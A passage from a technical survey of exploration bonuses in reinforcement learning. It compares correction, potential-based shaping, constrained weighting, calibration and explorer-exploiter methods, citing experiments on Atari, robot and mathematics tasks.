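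$$\Omega = V_E + V_I - \big(Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')\big)$$

It then adds a correction to the bonus $F$:

$$F_2 = \begin{cases} \min(0,\ \Omega-\varepsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E \\ \max(0,\ \Omega) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E \end{cases}$$

The correction is zero unless the bonus disagrees with the task. If an action is worse than average for the task but its total value is not below average, the correction lowers its bonus just enough to bring the total below average. If an action is at least average for the task but its total value is below average, the correction raises its bonus just enough to bring the total up to average. For example, suppose the policy's average task value is 5 and its average bonus value is 2, for a total of 7.

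| Action | Task value | Bonus value | Total | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore a side room | 4 | 4 | 8 | just under 7 |
| Head for the exit | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 | 7 |
| Stand still | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

ADOPS works even if episodes never end and the bonus depends on later actions. But it may give the agent almost no signal about which action is better. In the first two rows, heading for the exit is worth 1.5 more in task reward than exploring the side room, yet after the correction the two totals differ only by ε, which was 10⁻⁷ in the experiments.

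Suppose the agent has settled on an action with a task value of 5.5 and a large bonus, while another action has a task value of 6 and a small bonus. ADOPS raises the better action only to a tie, so the agent has no incentive to switch. The proof rules out this outcome by assuming that training settles only on stable policies. The agent's policy is unstable because, if it mixes the two actions, the worse one falls below the average task value and becomes slightly less attractive in total. The proof therefore assumes that the learning algorithm will find and follow this tiny difference, but a noisy neural network may not.

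The proof also uses exact values, while a real agent has only its critics' estimates. These estimates are least accurate early in training, when the agent most needs to explore. If a critic wrongly rates a promising action below average, ADOPS will remove the bonus that might have led the agent to try it. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested ADOPES, which introduces the correction gradually, from none at the start of training to full strength at the end.

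All of these methods were tested in Montezuma's Revenge with PPO and RND. GRM worked best with a delay of 1 in preliminary runs, but its normalised and unnormalised versions both scored significantly below plain RND over ten runs each (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031, respectively). All three versions of ADOPS, with 20 runs each, scored significantly higher than GRM. They also scored higher on average than plain RND, but the difference was significant only for ADOPES (p = 0.038).

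This is good evidence that ADOPS suits long games better than PBIM or GRM. The evidence that it improves on an uncorrected bonus is weaker, because it comes from only one of three variants, which left the bonus largely uncorrected early on. The scores also cannot confirm the guarantee, since none of these agents was proven to have found the best policy for the game.

### A potential over what the agent knows

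Designers can also build a bonus from a potential from the start, so that it needs no correction. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) derives a potential from a learned measure of how differently states behave, and rewards the agent for the discounted change in that potential. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) used potentials that depend on all of the agent's experience, including earlier episodes.

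Their analysis treats learning as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Its state combines the agent's situation with the agent's history $h$, which determines its beliefs about the environment. In their example, a caterpillar can eat from a weed for a reward of 21 per step or move to a nearby bush for a reward of −5. The bush has a 10 per cent chance of offering 150 per step and otherwise offers nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying on the weed is worth 420, committing to the bush is worth 280, and checking the bush and returning if it is empty is worth 600. An agent that ignores its ability to learn will compare only the first two values and stay on the weed.

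Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is the reward the agent could expect from its current situation with only its initial knowledge, and the value of information is how much its experience has added to that expected reward. Many algorithms neglect the value of information, and an exploration bonus can make up for this. Watching a noisy television has no value of information, because nothing the agent sees there helps it earn more reward.

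If $\phi(h)$ is a potential over histories, the bonus is

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

For instance, $\phi$ could be the number of different states the agent has ever visited. Lidayan and colleagues argue that PBIM is unsuitable for potentials like this, because it cancels the bonus at the end of each episode even though what the agent has learned remains useful.

Lidayan and colleagues proved their exact result for meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm searches for a good learning algorithm and judges each candidate by its total reward over a whole lifetime of learning. Over that lifetime the shaping terms telescope to $-\phi(h_0)$, which is the same for every candidate, so the best learning algorithm stays the best. They also proved the converse, that no other form of bonus preserves the best algorithm in every such problem.

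Lidayan and colleagues tested this with two slot machines, one paying out 10 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. An inner agent had ten pulls to find and use the better machine, and the outer algorithm tended at first to produce agents that explored too much. Setting the potential to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first produced good agents sooner and still allowed the outer algorithm to reach the best strategy. When they used the same number directly as a reward, the outer algorithm settled on agents that kept pulling the first machine to pay out, even if it was the worse one.

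The result for ordinary reinforcement learning is weaker. Over an episode that starts at step $t$ and lasts $N$ steps, the shaping terms add up to $\gamma^N\phi(h_{t+N}) - \phi(h_t)$, and the agent can influence the first of these. However, a potential that only increases and has an upper limit must eventually almost stop growing. Lidayan and colleagues proved that, for any margin ε, after enough training a policy that maximises the shaped return is within ε of the best true return. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes.

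It also assumes that all episodes have the same length. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 10, finishing at step 100 instead of step 200 would raise the shaping total by about 2.3. To remove this advantage, Lidayan and colleagues calculate the final term as if the potential had stayed constant until the time limit.

Their experiments compared these potentials with ordinary bonuses:

- **Levers.** One of 100 levers paid a reward of 10. With the number of different levers tried as the potential, a DQN agent explored more than one without a bonus and still settled on the right lever. An entropy bonus made the agent swing between the right lever and the others.
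- **Mountain Car.** A PPO agent rewarded for its distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward. Using that distance as an ordinary potential was safe but didn't help, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to gain speed. The greatest distance so far, slightly smoothed, worked better as a potential because it never falls, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.
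- **A noisy television.** In an eight-state corridor, an agent with a strong prediction-error bonus watched a television instead of walking to the reward. Lidayan and colleagues replaced the bonus with one potential for novel states and another for the best accuracy so far of the agent's predictions. The agent then found the reward sooner than without a bonus.

The television experiment is the least convincing evidence that such potentials help exploration. Lidayan and colleagues set the novelty of each state by hand and gave the highest values to the half of the corridor that contained the reward, so the potential also guided the agent toward the reward.

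### What remains of the push to explore

Bahrpeyma points out that these guarantees do not show that a corrected bonus still helps. If every policy earns the same total bonus, the bonus would give an agent that fully understood its rewards no reason to explore.

PBIM encourages exploration only through its timing. It gives the agent a reward now and a penalty later, and until the agent has learned about the penalty, it acts as if the bonus added to its total reward. Forbes and colleagues openly rely on this, describing the long delay as a way to make it harder for the agent to discover that the bonus is futile. The extra exploration therefore comes from the agent's mistaken estimates and disappears as they improve.

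A corrected bonus works only if the agent finds the task reward before it learns to ignore the bonus. In DoorKey at γ = 0.99, the agent took 1.67 million steps to converge with normalised PBIM, compared with 1.46 million with the uncorrected bonus and 2.95 million with no bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that PBIM was slower than the uncorrected bonus because the agent learned to ignore it too early. A corrected count bonus also helped some agents in the MiniGrid study by Villalobos-Arias and colleagues.

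Harder games may need an incentive that lasts longer. Forbes and colleagues also tried fading the RND bonus to zero by the middle of training in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent did well at first, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. ADOPS can keep some incentive throughout training because it removes only the part of the bonus that conflicts with the task. The history-based potentials of Lidayan and colleagues also provide a real incentive in ordinary reinforcement learning, so their guarantee applies only once the potential has almost stopped growing.

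No correction can make a bonus reward the right kind of exploration. In the alarm example from Viteri and colleagues, a count bonus favours skipping the informative inspection. Taking the bonus back removes that incentive but leaves the agent indifferent between inspecting and skipping.

A potential based on knowledge does better, but only in the timing of its rewards. Suppose the potential is minus the agent's uncertainty, which starts at one bit, and γ = 0.99. Inspecting removes the uncertainty and earns 1 immediately. An agent that never learned anything would earn 0.01 per step forever, for a discounted total that is also 1. An agent that calculated both totals would still be indifferent, while one that learns mostly from immediate rewards would inspect.

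## Setting the bonus weight and separating exploration from the task

A designer can also keep a bonus unchanged but limit its influence on the final policy. The simplest way is to lower its weight to zero before training ends. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, so the bonus no longer affects which policy is optimal.

This guarantee applies to the objective, not to the behavior the agent has already learned. An agent that has learned to circle near the goal does little else, so when the bonus disappears it rarely takes actions that earn task reward. The critic may also keep predicting bonuses that no longer exist. Something like this may have happened when Forbes and colleagues faded the bonus in Montezuma's Revenge and the score never recovered. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) got a better result in the same game in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*,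 where their agent averaged 2,217 points with a steadily shrinking RND bonus and 2,500 with a constant one.

Performance depends heavily on how fast the bonus shrinks. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) varied this speed for a count bonus by letting each visit add anything from 0.01 to 100 to the count. Bonuses that shrank slowly disrupted training, and bonuses that shrank quickly produced too little exploration. The effect was strongest in a hallway where the agent had to stop at a goal and stay there, with unexplored squares beyond it. The right speed depends on how hard the task reward is to find, which the designer usually doesn't know.

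### Advice that never enters the reward

Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) is the method that Behboudian and colleagues proposed after finding the mistake in the earlier proof about arbitrary advice. The agent learns its action values $Q$ from the task reward alone. Separately, it learns $A(s,a)$, the discounted advice reward that it can expect after each action. When it acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest

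$$Q(s,a) + \xi\,A(s,a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode, so the advice has no direct effect after $C$ episodes. Suppose the task value is 0.6 for going left and 0.5 for going right, and going right also has an advice value of 0.3. The agent goes right until ξ drops below 1/3 and goes left after that.

Because the advice never enters the reward, the agent has no old bonuses to unlearn. However, Behboudian and colleagues used Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy the agent is currently following. Its estimates therefore reflect the advised behaviour for a while, and the agent has to keep exploring after the advice ends to correct them.

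In the two-by-two grid where the earlier method had failed, PIES found the shortest route even with bad advice. With good advice, it also learned faster than plain Sarsa in a 20-by-20 grid and in Cart Pole. But Behboudian and colleagues chose $C$ to suit the quality of the advice. In the small grid, 5 worked best for bad advice and 50 for good. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose $C$ this way. The researchers also tested PIES only with tables and a simple linear method, not with neural networks.

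### Letting a constraint set the weight

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), from Chen and colleagues, adjusts the weight during training. Let $T(\pi)$ be a policy's true return and $B(\pi)$ its total bonus. The method starts from a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\; T(\pi) + B(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad T(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} T(\pi')$$

Only policies that are best for the task meet the constraint, so the bonus can do no more than choose among them. Nobody knows the highest possible true return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as a stand-in. A Lagrange multiplier α turns the constraint into part of the objective:

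$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\; T(\pi) + B(\pi) + \alpha\,\big[T(\pi) - T(\pi_{\text{task}})\big]$$

For a given α, the mixed policy π maximises $(1+\alpha)T + B$, which is equivalent to using a bonus weight of $1/(1+\alpha)$. The multiplier then moves according to

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha - \eta\,\big[T(\pi) - T(\pi_{\text{task}})\big]$$

where η is a step size. If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy, α rises and the bonus counts for less. This resembles SAC's automatic temperature tuning, so it could overshoot in the same way.

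In the earlier example of three behaviours, finishing the task has a true return of 1 and a bonus of 0.5, while circling has a true return of 0 and a bonus of 3. EIPO starts with α = 0.5, so the mixed policy's objective is 2 for finishing and 3 for circling. If the task-only policy finishes while the mixed policy circles, the gap in true return is 1. With the step size of 0.005 that Chen and colleagues used, α reaches 1.5 after 200 updates, and above that value the objective is higher for finishing. But if the task-only policy is still idling, the gap is zero and α doesn't change. The constraint therefore only holds the mixed policy to the true return that the task-only policy achieves.

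Collecting separate experience for two policies would double the cost, so EIPO lets one policy act at a time:

- While the task-only policy acts, the method improves the mixed policy.
- While the mixed policy acts, the method improves the task-only policy, which can learn from rewards that it would not have found itself.

EIPO corrects for the difference between the two policies by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under them, capped as in PPO. This works only if the policies are similar, and the derivation assumes that they are identical whenever the task-only policy starts to act. Switching the acting policy after every batch worked badly, probably because neither policy trained enough between switches. EIPO instead switches when the current stage stops improving its objective, and it updates α only at the end of a stage in which the task-only policy acts.

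### EIPO on Atari and on robots

In 2022, Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with PPO and an RND bonus on 61 Atari games. They ran each method at least five times per game, mostly for about 49 million frames. They estimated how often a run of one method would outscore a run of another on the same game, counting a tie as half a win. RND with a fixed weight beat PPO without a bonus 49 per cent of the time, so on average the bonus did not help. EIPO beat PPO 65 per cent of the time and a steadily fading bonus 59 per cent.

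EIPO and the fading version also rescaled the task reward by a running measure of its spread. The table gives average scores in four games, and one column shows the effect of rescaling alone.

| Game | No bonus | RND | RND, rescaled | RND, rescaled and fading | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
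| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

In James Bond, rescaling accounts for most of the difference between RND and EIPO. In Star Gunner, rescaling had almost no effect, so the changing weight was probably more important. EIPO scored lower than PPO without a bonus in Gopher and several other games, so the constraint did not always prevent the bonus from reducing the task reward.

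The multiplier rose over time in most games, so the bonus faded. In Carnival, the multiplier fell towards the end of training, strengthening the bonus, while the score jumped. A schedule that only fades the bonus could not have reproduced this pattern. Chen and colleagues also tried five fixed bonus weights for RND on each of six games, and EIPO outperformed these tuned versions.

EIPO has its own settings, including the starting value and step size of α. Its results were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with an ICM bonus and kept the same settings. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did badly because EIPO could not switch the bonus off completely. The bonus weight, $1/(1+\alpha)$, can become small but never reaches zero.

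*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) compared EIPO with other methods on 29 simulated robot tasks, where the added term was a carefully designed progress reward. EIPO did better than training on the task reward alone but no better than training on the designed reward alone. The task-only policy was often poor, so the condition of matching it was easy to meet.

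Lee and colleagues' own method, Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO), instead requires the mixed policy to match a policy trained only on the designed reward. HEPO beat that policy in 62 per cent of comparisons. It also has each policy collect half of every batch. When Lee and colleagues made the policies take turns, as in EIPO, performance dropped midway through training and never caught up.

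In another test of HEPO, twelve graduate students wrote rewards for a robot arm that had to open a cabinet. With nine of the twelve rewards, HEPO did significantly better than training on the student's reward alone. This is useful evidence because the rewards contained ordinary mistakes, such as a sign error that rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. But HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy for the task.

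### Calibrating the bonus against one success

Choosing the weight from the size of the task reward takes less compute. *Venture* (Yardımcı, 2026) does this for GR00T N1.7, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A successful episode earns a reward of 1. Each time the model chooses its next movements, it also earns a bonus if the RND error is above the error's running average. The bonus is the number of standard deviations above that average, multiplied by the weight. Yardımcı sets the weight once, at the start of training, so that the bonuses in an average episode add up to a tenth of the reward for a success.

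The tenth is only an average, so an agent that learned to reach unusually novel states could collect much more. The bonus also compares each state with the recent past, so some states will always earn it. Yardımcı deliberately keeps the bonus active because a faster solution may exist and a real robot's surroundings keep changing.

The calibration depends on how the running statistics start. Yardımcı checked this by replaying 900 stored episodes in 205 rounds, updating the statistics and the novelty predictor after each round. When the statistics started from the first batch of data, an episode's novelty was worth 0.04 to 0.05 of a success over the next four rounds and 0.08 to 0.09 later. When they started from a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a common default, the value averaged 2.3 to 2.9 successes from the fifth round on. That is more than twenty times the target and would make novelty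 worth more than completing the task.

The likely reason is that the raw errors were small. Suppose the average bonus before weighting is 0.016 in the first round. An episode has up to 32 calls to the model, so a weight of about 0.2 gives the intended total of 0.1. Once the statistics have adapted, the average bonus is about 0.4 for a bell-shaped distribution, and the same weight gives a total of 32 × 0.2 × 0.4, or about 2.5.

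With the correct start, the bonus did not help the robot solve new tasks. Yardımcı trained on 90 simulated tasks, and the starting model had failed all ten attempts at 65 of them. On those 65, the run with the bonus succeeded in 3 of 1,156 episodes and the run without it in 5 of 1,106. Either the bonus was too weak to change where the robot went, or reaching new states was not enough to solve a new task.

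The bonus may have helped the robot keep its old skills. On ten tasks left out of training, the starting model solved 74 of 100 episodes, the model trained with the bonus solved 75, and the one trained without it solved 66. The difference between the two trained models could be due to chance (p = 0.12), and Yardımcı trained only one model of each kind.

The same calibration would not carry over to GRPO, which can enlarge even a small bonus when it scales its advantages.

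### An explorer and an exploiter

*Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* points out that the right balance between the bonus and the task reward may vary between states as well as between tasks. A single weight cannot provide this, but it can be done with two separate policies, an explorer that learns from the bonus and an exploiter that learns from the task reward using the explorer's experience. If the explorer receives only the bonus, the weight does not matter in principle, because it just rescales the explorer's rewards.

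*Deep Learning of Intrinsically Motivated Options in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Bagot, Mets and colleagues, 2022) presents Deep Explore Options, a method that lets the exploiter decide when to explore. Besides the game's actions, the exploiter has one action per explorer, which gives that explorer control for 50 steps. The exploiter attributes the task reward from those steps to that choice, so it can learn where exploring helps. All the policies learn from the same replay buffer and share the layers that process images. Sharing these layers made the system about 50 per cent smaller and faster than one with separate networks.

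Bagot and colleagues used two explorers. One received the RND bonus, and the other received a small penalty at every step, which made familiar actions look worse than untried ones. They ran the method five times on each of 11 Atari games, using the same Rainbow agent as the 2019 Atari comparison. It scored about the same as Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration and Rainbow with a weighted RND bonus, but did worse than ε-greedy in Gravitar and worse than the weighted bonus in Montezuma's Revenge.

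Its main advantage was robustness. Adding a third explorer with completely random rewards did no visible harm in the three games tested. In Pitfall, both ordinary explorers ran into penalties, but the exploiter learned to ignore these explorers and kept its score near zero, which is good for that game. Changing the length of an exploratory period from 50 steps to 15 or 200 made little difference.

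### The cost of learning from another policy's experience

Schäfer and colleagues trained an explorer on task reward plus bonus and an exploiter on task reward alone. The exploiter learns from the explorer's data, which may contain few of the actions the exploiter would choose. Their actor-critic version weights each action by the exploiter's probability of choosing it divided by the explorer's. If these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.01, the action gets a weight of 90. Extreme weights often coincided with sudden drops in the exploiter's return.

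In some tasks, the exploiter reached high returns in up to 40 per cent fewer episodes than the best single-policy agent. It was also less affected by badly chosen bonus weights and rates of fading. But the results varied widely. With a count bonus in a 14-row grid that required a long series of correct moves, the separate exploiter averaged 0.65 over training, while a single policy averaged 0.94. A version based on DQN did well in such grids, but its average returns were near or below zero in the hallway tasks.

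Schäfer and colleagues found that penalising differences between the explorer's and exploiter's policies made returns steadier. But the penalty can also stop the explorer from exploring, and staying close to the exploiter is a poor way to search when the exploiter has found nothing. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this method on Atari, with a penalty that kept the explorer close to the exploiter. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, while the same RND bonus without separate policies scored 2,500.

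### Exploring with one language model and training another

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, keep the two roles in entirely separate language models. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), trains models to solve mathematics problems in three stages:

1. An explorer trains with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, plus an RND bonus computed from the model's internal representations. Only correct answers earn the bonus, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by producing unfamiliar nonsense.
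2. A filter keeps answers that are correct, finish within a length limit and contain no repetition loops. It then selects the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in all.
3. A student model, which starts from the same weights as the explorer did, learns to imitate these answers. It then trains by reinforcement learning on correctness alone.

The full version repeats this for four rounds, with several explorers in parallel, and lowers the bonus weight from 0.75 to 0.25. Each new round starts from the previous round's student. The main baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses Clip-Higher. Every method had 300 updates, except for one longer DAPO run. ExpDis used 200 of its updates to train explorers and 100 to train students. The table gives percentages averaged over five sets of problems for two Qwen3 models.

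| Method | 1.7B, one answer | 1.7B, best of 64 | 4B, one answer | 4B, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.4 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 79.9 |
| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 81.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus added | 45.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 |
| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 82.8 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 84.5 |
| ExpDis, full version | 51.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 |

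Two of these rows, the longer DAPO run and DAPO with the bonus, look calculated rather than measured. For all three models and all seven attempt counts, the longer DAPO run scores within 0.01 points of the midpoint between ordinary DAPO and one round of ExpDis. DAPO with the bonus always scores a quarter of the way from ordinary DAPO back to the starting model. Separate training runs would almost never line up like this in all 21 cases. Without the underlying measurements, these rows are not good evidence that longer training falls short of ExpDis or that adding the bonus directly does harm.

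The comparison with ordinary DAPO avoids this problem but doesn't isolate the bonus, because ExpDis also teaches the student from filtered answers, which could help even if the explorer had no bonus. Running the procedure with a bonus weight of zero would separate the two effects. The filter and the final stage both matter. On AIME 2024 problems, the 1.7B model scored 52.8 per cent with both, 49.8 with either one missing and 50.1 with DAPO.

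The bonus weight still matters with separate models, since the student can learn only from what the explorer finds. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 2 increased the explorer's average number of different final answers per problem from 12.6 to 23.6, while the student's average fell from 9.9 to 7.9.

### Guarantees, settings and tests

| Remedy | Guarantee | What the designer has to choose | Where researchers tested it |
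|---|---|---|---|
| Fading the bonus | The final objective is the true return | How fast to fade | Atari games; for PIES, two grids and Cart Pole |
| Constraint (EIPO) | The ideal problem allows only the best policies for the task, but the practical version has no such guarantee | Starting multiplier, its step size and the original bonus weight | 61 Atari games and simulated robots |
| Calibration (Venture) | None | The bonus's share of a success and how to start the statistics | Simulated robot-arm tasks, with one training run per setting |
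| Separate learners | The exploiter's objective is the true return; for ExpDis, this holds in the student's final stage | How long to explore, or the explorer's bonus weight and the filter | 11 Atari games, small grids and mathematics problems |

Fading and calibration add almost no computation. EIPO trains two policies on the same amount of experience, which takes more memory. Lee and colleagues warn that this may be a serious obstacle for large language models. ExpDis can train its models one after another, but it uses two thirds of its updates to train explorers that it then discards.

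Separate learners offer the most protection against a bad bonus, because the exploiter can ignore an explorer that finds nothing useful. ADOPS also protects the task throughout training, but it depends on accurate estimates of which actions the bonus wrongly favours. An exploiter does not need those estimates, but it needs enough experience of the actions it will eventually take.
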